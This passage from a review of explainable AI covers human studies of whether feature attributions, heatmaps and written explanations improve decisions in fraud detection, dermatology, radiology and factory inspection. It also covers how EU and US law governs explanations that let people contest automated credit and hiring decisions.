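Earlier work on fraud detection supports this. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on fraud analysts reviewing payments to an online retailer. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. It reached drastically different conclusions and found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods added any benefit. Several researchers, including Jesus, worked on both studies.

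Two studies from 2021 had already raised doubts outside fraud detection. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

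### Technical scores do not predict what people find clear

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use scores that a computer can calculate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether these scores predict people's reactions.

One score measures sparsity, or how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. It divides the sum of the absolute contributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the applicant whose income contributed 11 points and debt ratio 9, the score is 20 / 14.2 = 1.41. If one feature had contributed all 20 points, the score would be 1, the lowest possible. Researchers often assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand.

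A deletion test measures an explanation's faithfulness by removing features in order of importance and recording how quickly the model's uncertainty rises. If removing late payments produces 60% of the total rise, also removing the debt ratio brings it to 90%, and removing income completes it, the score is 1 − (0.6 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.17. A lower score is better because a good explanation ranks the features that the model relies on most first.

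Attributions with a baseline of zeros had the best deletion score, but participants rated them the most confusing. Filtered conditional values were the sparsest, and participants also found them confusing. In a case-by-case comparison of scores and ratings, none of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparser attributions were associated with lower confidence.

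The result for sparsity may partly reflect the design of the screen. Every chart showed four features, so a sparse attribution had shorter bars but the same number of them. A screen that left out negligible features might have produced a different result. The deletion test is still useful for its original purpose of checking an attribution against the model. People's ratings cannot replace it, because people usually have no way of knowing what the model computed.

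### What doctors do with explanations

Much of the research on clinicians measures their opinions of explanations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists many hospital studies of SHAP that relied on questionnaires, interviews or focus groups, and most of these studies had favorable results. Most of the heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought that SHAP charts gave an excellent quick overview. These findings are evidence only that clinicians find the explanations clear.

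Other studies measure how readily professionals accept software's advice, but greater acceptance improves decisions only if the advice is right. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide on blood products for patients before surgery. They accepted the software's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation.

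Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. The AI was always right about ten of the photographs and wrong about the other two. Some participants saw only its prediction and stated confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar pictures or a text written by a language model.

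| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations look best overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when it was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the explanations would do more harm than good if that model was right less than about 58% of the time. The heatmap made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong. Like the heatmaps of the two melanoma models, it may have shown little more than where the mole was.

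Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT) reports that clinicians did best when the AI gave no explanation, but in the preprint this difference was not statistically significant. The doctors' confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps and written explanations. One benefit of the written explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

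Wrong AI predictions barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which supports this view. But the doctors were wrong almost nine times out of ten without help, and copying a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy when the doctor would have been wrong anyway. The experiment may therefore have missed much of their over-reliance.

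Doctors also relied more on the AI when they saw its answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, which seems sensible, although the order made no difference to final accuracy.

Results for Shapley-based explanations are similar. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight hospital doctors set insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw which measurements had influenced the recommendation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice may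 explain some of it, since the doctors saw the same patients in all three rounds. Their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 and then to 8.5 out of 10.

He and colleagues then secretly scrambled the explanations for ten patients, so that features appeared with the wrong contributions. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. Those doctors had gained the most from correct explanations, so those who most need help may be the least able to spot a wrong one.

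### Explanations that a reader can check

Explanations helped in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. All of them saw an AI quality score, and about half also saw a heatmap of the suspected fault. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

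| Outcome | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | X-rays: score only | X-rays: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Average time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

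The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points in radiology without slowing either group. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faulty and faultless images, so nobody can score well by approving everything.

The factory workers followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. The radiologists' gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they reported a lesion in about 32% of the healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with them. They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, so some of their improvement came from agreeing with a model that was usually right. Both experiments provide little evidence about how people handle the AI's mistakes, because its reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each. Senoner now works for EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers.

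The factory task suited heatmaps unusually well. If the map highlights a corner of a circuit board, a worker can check there for a missing component without knowing how the model works or whether the map describes its reasoning correctly. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, who had no factory experience, the heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. This suggests that the heatmaps helped mainly by showing people where to look.

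A Shapley value is harder to check. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant's debt ratio is 0.45, but cannot tell from the application whether it should add 9 points to the risk. The officer can only compare the number with a general sense of what matters in lending, and almost any prominent feature will sound plausible.

Ease of checking is probably not the only factor. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The neurosurgeons may not have needed help locating suspicious areas.

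Written reasoning has also helped some specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed cases with help from GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy was 7.2% higher when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists can check each step against the image and the patient's history, whereas the primary care doctors in the skin experiment were working outside their specialty. GPT-4's explanations were not feature attributions, so the result does not show that a better chart of Shapley values would have the same effect.

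### Finding faults in the model

An explanation that doesn't improve the decision it explains may still be useful, because a developer can use it to find a fault and fix it for all later decisions. Most of the evidence consists of individual cases, such as the classifier that relied on the word "Posting" or the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. These cases show that explanations can expose faults, but not how often they do, since developers rarely publish searches that found nothing.

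Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a small experiment with LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture LIME highlighted, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

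This effect is much larger than any found in the experiments on single decisions, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers had planted one obvious fault, and a patch of snow is easy to recognize. The study also had no comparison group that was given only more time to look at the pictures. By contrast, the online workers in the caption test by Kim and colleagues did little better than chance with heatmaps. Explanations therefore seem most useful for finding faults when the reader has technical training and the fault is easy to recognize on sight.

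*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers. The developers cared most about understanding the model, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense.

In the insulin project, the developers prioritized explanations that made clinical sense. Experts objected to some entries in the early explanations, for example because they gave too much weight to missing records. The developers then added penalties to the explanation software so that it would produce fewer such entries. The share of entries that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but the model that recommended the doses stayed the same. If the model did rely on missing records, the revised explanations would make that harder to notice. The developers could have kept the original explanations for their own use and investigated whether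 the model needed retraining.

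## Whether feature explanations let people challenge a decision

People turned down by a bank or an employer may want to understand the decision, get a different result next time, or show that the decision was wrong. These aims need different information. To understand a refusal, a loan applicant may only need to know that late payments counted most against them. To get approved next time, they need to know what they can change, such as paying off a debt. To show that the bank made a mistake, they need evidence, such as proof that they paid on time.

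Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that researchers have worked much more on changing the next outcome (recourse) than on overturning a mistaken decision (contestability). A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and changes their circumstances, while one who contests it argues that the bank should have approved them as they were.

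### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 judgment on the credit bureau SCHUFA means that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

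In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

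An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the formula, her value on each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied, in a form that would help her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. But the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Her right to check her own data comes from another part of Article 15. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

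Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, adds to these rights. It covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. Consumers can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and ask the lender to review the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision about them and the role a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk systems include software for hiring and credit scoring. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may matter more for jobs than for loans. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment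 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in stages, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect before the first of those dates.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

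The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to machine learning in two circulars. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the first said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that lenders may not rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those are not their actual reasons.

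The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with 66 other documents, including one on algorithmic scores in hiring. The status of the 2023 circular is unclear. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) does not list it among the withdrawn credit documents. But the law firm WBK, in *Federal Regulatory Developments*, describes "multiple guidance items" on the subject as withdrawn, and the CFPB now marks the circular's web page as archived. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same content as the 2022 one. Lenders should not rely on that report unless the CFPB confirms it, since the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

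The duty does not depend on these circulars. NCLC points out that the withdrawals left the Act, Regulation B and its official interpretations unchanged. An April 2026 rule amended Regulation B, but none of the three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons for a refusal.

### How a lender turns attributions into reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. For scoring systems, its official interpretations accept two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Both methods calculate a feature attribution, and they differ only in the baseline.

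Suppose that applicants whom the bank only just approves have, on average, an income of $60,000, a debt ratio of 0.40 and 1.4 late payments. The bank's original formula gives the refused applicant, whose predicted risk was 46%, these contributions to the log-odds:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.00 | +0.80 |
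| Debt ratio | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Income | +0.24 | +0.24 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method names late payments and the debt ratio, and the second names late payments and income. Both answers correctly describe the same formula. Lenders with more complicated models can use Shapley values in the same way, although the reasons may change whenever they retrain the model.

The bank then replaces each feature with a phrase. The regulation's sample form uses "excessive obligations in relation to income" for a high debt ratio. Some features have no matching phrase, and in 2023 the CFPB warned lenders not to "simply select the closest" one, as the law firm Adams & Reese explains in *No Safe Harbor for Inaccurate Adverse Action Notices*. The official interpretations do not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and they state that listing more than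 four reasons is unlikely to help. A lawful notice can therefore leave out the feature's value, the size of its contribution and the baseline.

### What the applicant can argue from each document

Suppose the bank's record of the refused applicant contains two mistakes. Two of the three late payments belong to someone else with the same name, and the monthly debt payments of $1,800 include $600 for a car loan that the applicant has already repaid. The true values are one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.30, for which the formula predicts a risk of 15%, below the bank's limit of 20%. Correcting only the late payments would give 24%, and correcting only the debt ratio 32%, so the applicant has to find both mistakes to get below the limit.

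| Document | What it tells the applicant | What the applicant can argue |
|---|---|---|
| List of top features | Late payments and the debt ratio counted most against you | Little, because the applicant did pay late once and does have debts |
| Counterfactual | With no late payments, we would have approved you | Little, because the applicant did pay late once |
| Full record | The date and lender of each late payment, and the monthly payment on each loan | Two late payments are someone else's and the car loan is repaid, so the bank should correct the record and run the model again |

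A different counterfactual would have exposed the mistakes. If the bank had written that it would approve someone with one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.39, the applicant would have noticed that they already qualified. But many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and the bank has no reason to choose this one. Adding the recorded values to the list of top features would also have worked, because the applicant could have disputed "three late payments" immediately. The contribution of +1.00 doesn't help prove the mistake, but in a model with hundreds of features the applicant could use it to decide which entries to check first.

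Applicants in the United States can usually see part of their record. If a credit report influenced the decision, they can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute its contents, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains. For other data, such as rental history, a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct errors. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

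### Why a strange explanation does not prove a mistake

Even if the record is correct, the applicant may find the explanation odd and argue that the model must be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this argument can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. They call a decision mistaken, given the features, if it implies that the person's probability of repaying is on one side of the lender's threshold when the true probability is on the other.

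A counterfactual might show a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved someone almost identical. If two such similar people should get the same decision, then one of the decisions would be wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the rejection.

LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chance of approval. If larger loans are in fact riskier, and LIME's linear model fits closely enough, some of the predicted probabilities near this applicant must be wrong. But the error could be as small as two percentage points, and correcting it would not change the decision for someone with a predicted risk of 46% when the limit is 20%.

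Both arguments also assume that the applicant's intuition is right, but it may be wrong. A bank can legitimately treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, however similar they are otherwise. A very high income can also come with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

Freiesleben and colleagues extend their conclusion to anchors, which are sets of conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision for similar cases. An anchor might show that the bank refuses almost everyone with a debt ratio above 0.40, while the applicant believes that another fact about them is enough to justify approval. Here their conclusion seems too weak. If that fact is sufficient and true of the applicant, the refusal was mistaken. However, the applicant could argue this without seeing the anchor, so the anchor still doesn't prove the mistake.

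An explanation that names a feature can reveal that a decision relied on wrong data or a forbidden ground. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that wrong data can justify reversing a decision, and they deliberately leave discrimination aside. When the data are wrong, the applicant can use the explanation to find what to check, but a bank statement or a letter from the car lender proves the mistake. The explanation can be a much larger part of the evidence when the decision relied on a forbidden ground.

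### What counterfactuals can contest

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether an explanation shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. This is a lower standard than that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask whether the explanation justifies reversing the decision, and it accounts for much of why their conclusions differ.

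Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough grounds to demand a review. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He needed to know that a better test score would have earned him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from past jobs to support his claim that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same score might not have such reports.

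The employer may also choose which counterfactual to disclose. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. A search for the smallest change might return only the extra year. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it is not the smallest change. To rule out discrimination, someone would also have to test combinations of protected attributes, because a model might accept a woman of color only if both her race and her sex were different. Testing every combination takes three tests for two attributes and 31 for five.

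These tests work only if the model takes the protected attribute as an input, which lenders' models usually do not. They cannot detect proxies, and the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending, PYMNTS reports. Proxies have also become harder to challenge because, as Cooley explains, Regulation B stopped recognizing claims based only on a practice's unequal effects on July 21, 2026. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations ask a federal court to block the change.

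A counterfactual can also show that a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun only because he is a vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, if he knows enough medicine to recognize it.

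Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find mistakes in the record, because the bank may never mention a limit that the applicant already meets. Asking applicants to confirm the bank's data would be easier.

### What further evidence a challenge needs

Both papers propose letting people run the model on inputs they choose. The loan applicant could enter one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.30, see the predicted risk fall to 15%, and send the bank proof of both values. Freiesleben and colleagues argue for reversing the decision on the assumption that the model is right about the corrected values, which a bank could hardly deny without doubting its own model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because many queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They also suggest that caseworkers help people decide what to ask,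 which would add to the cost.

An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that lenders should consider it, and offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often, provided the probabilities are accurate. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. It approves 100 people who each have a 15% risk, and about 15 of those decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 5% risk and the other half 25%. The bank now refuses the riskier half, most of whom would have repaid, and about 40 decisions are wrong. The new policy can still be better for the bank, because a 20% limit makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer.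 If turning away a good customer costs 1 unit, the total cost falls from 60 to 47.5. Considering new evidence can therefore be justified because it lowers the cost of errors, even when it increases their number.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want lenders to disclose whether equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That is not the chance that the bank's refusal was wrong, because if refusal is correct, the bank made no error, whatever the other models predict. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices, such as a random seed. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it is weak evidence that the applicant would repay.

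It is uncertain how much of this the law already provides. Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably entitles people to all of it, and that standard explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest a decision. The judgment in C-203/22 clearly supports access to personal data and treats information about alternative inputs as potentially sufficient, but it does not mention disagreement between models. The argument for disclosing such disagreement rests mainly on a passage about minimizing errors in the GDPR's preamble, which is a less secure basis.

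Both papers rely on proofs and hypothetical cases, and neither measured how often real challenges succeed. An applicant also has to trust that the explanation describes the model that made the decision. The Austrian customer could not tell why her good score had led to a refusal, and the explanation came from the same firm that produced the score. Checking such an explanation requires a regulator, a court or an independent expert with access to the scoring system.
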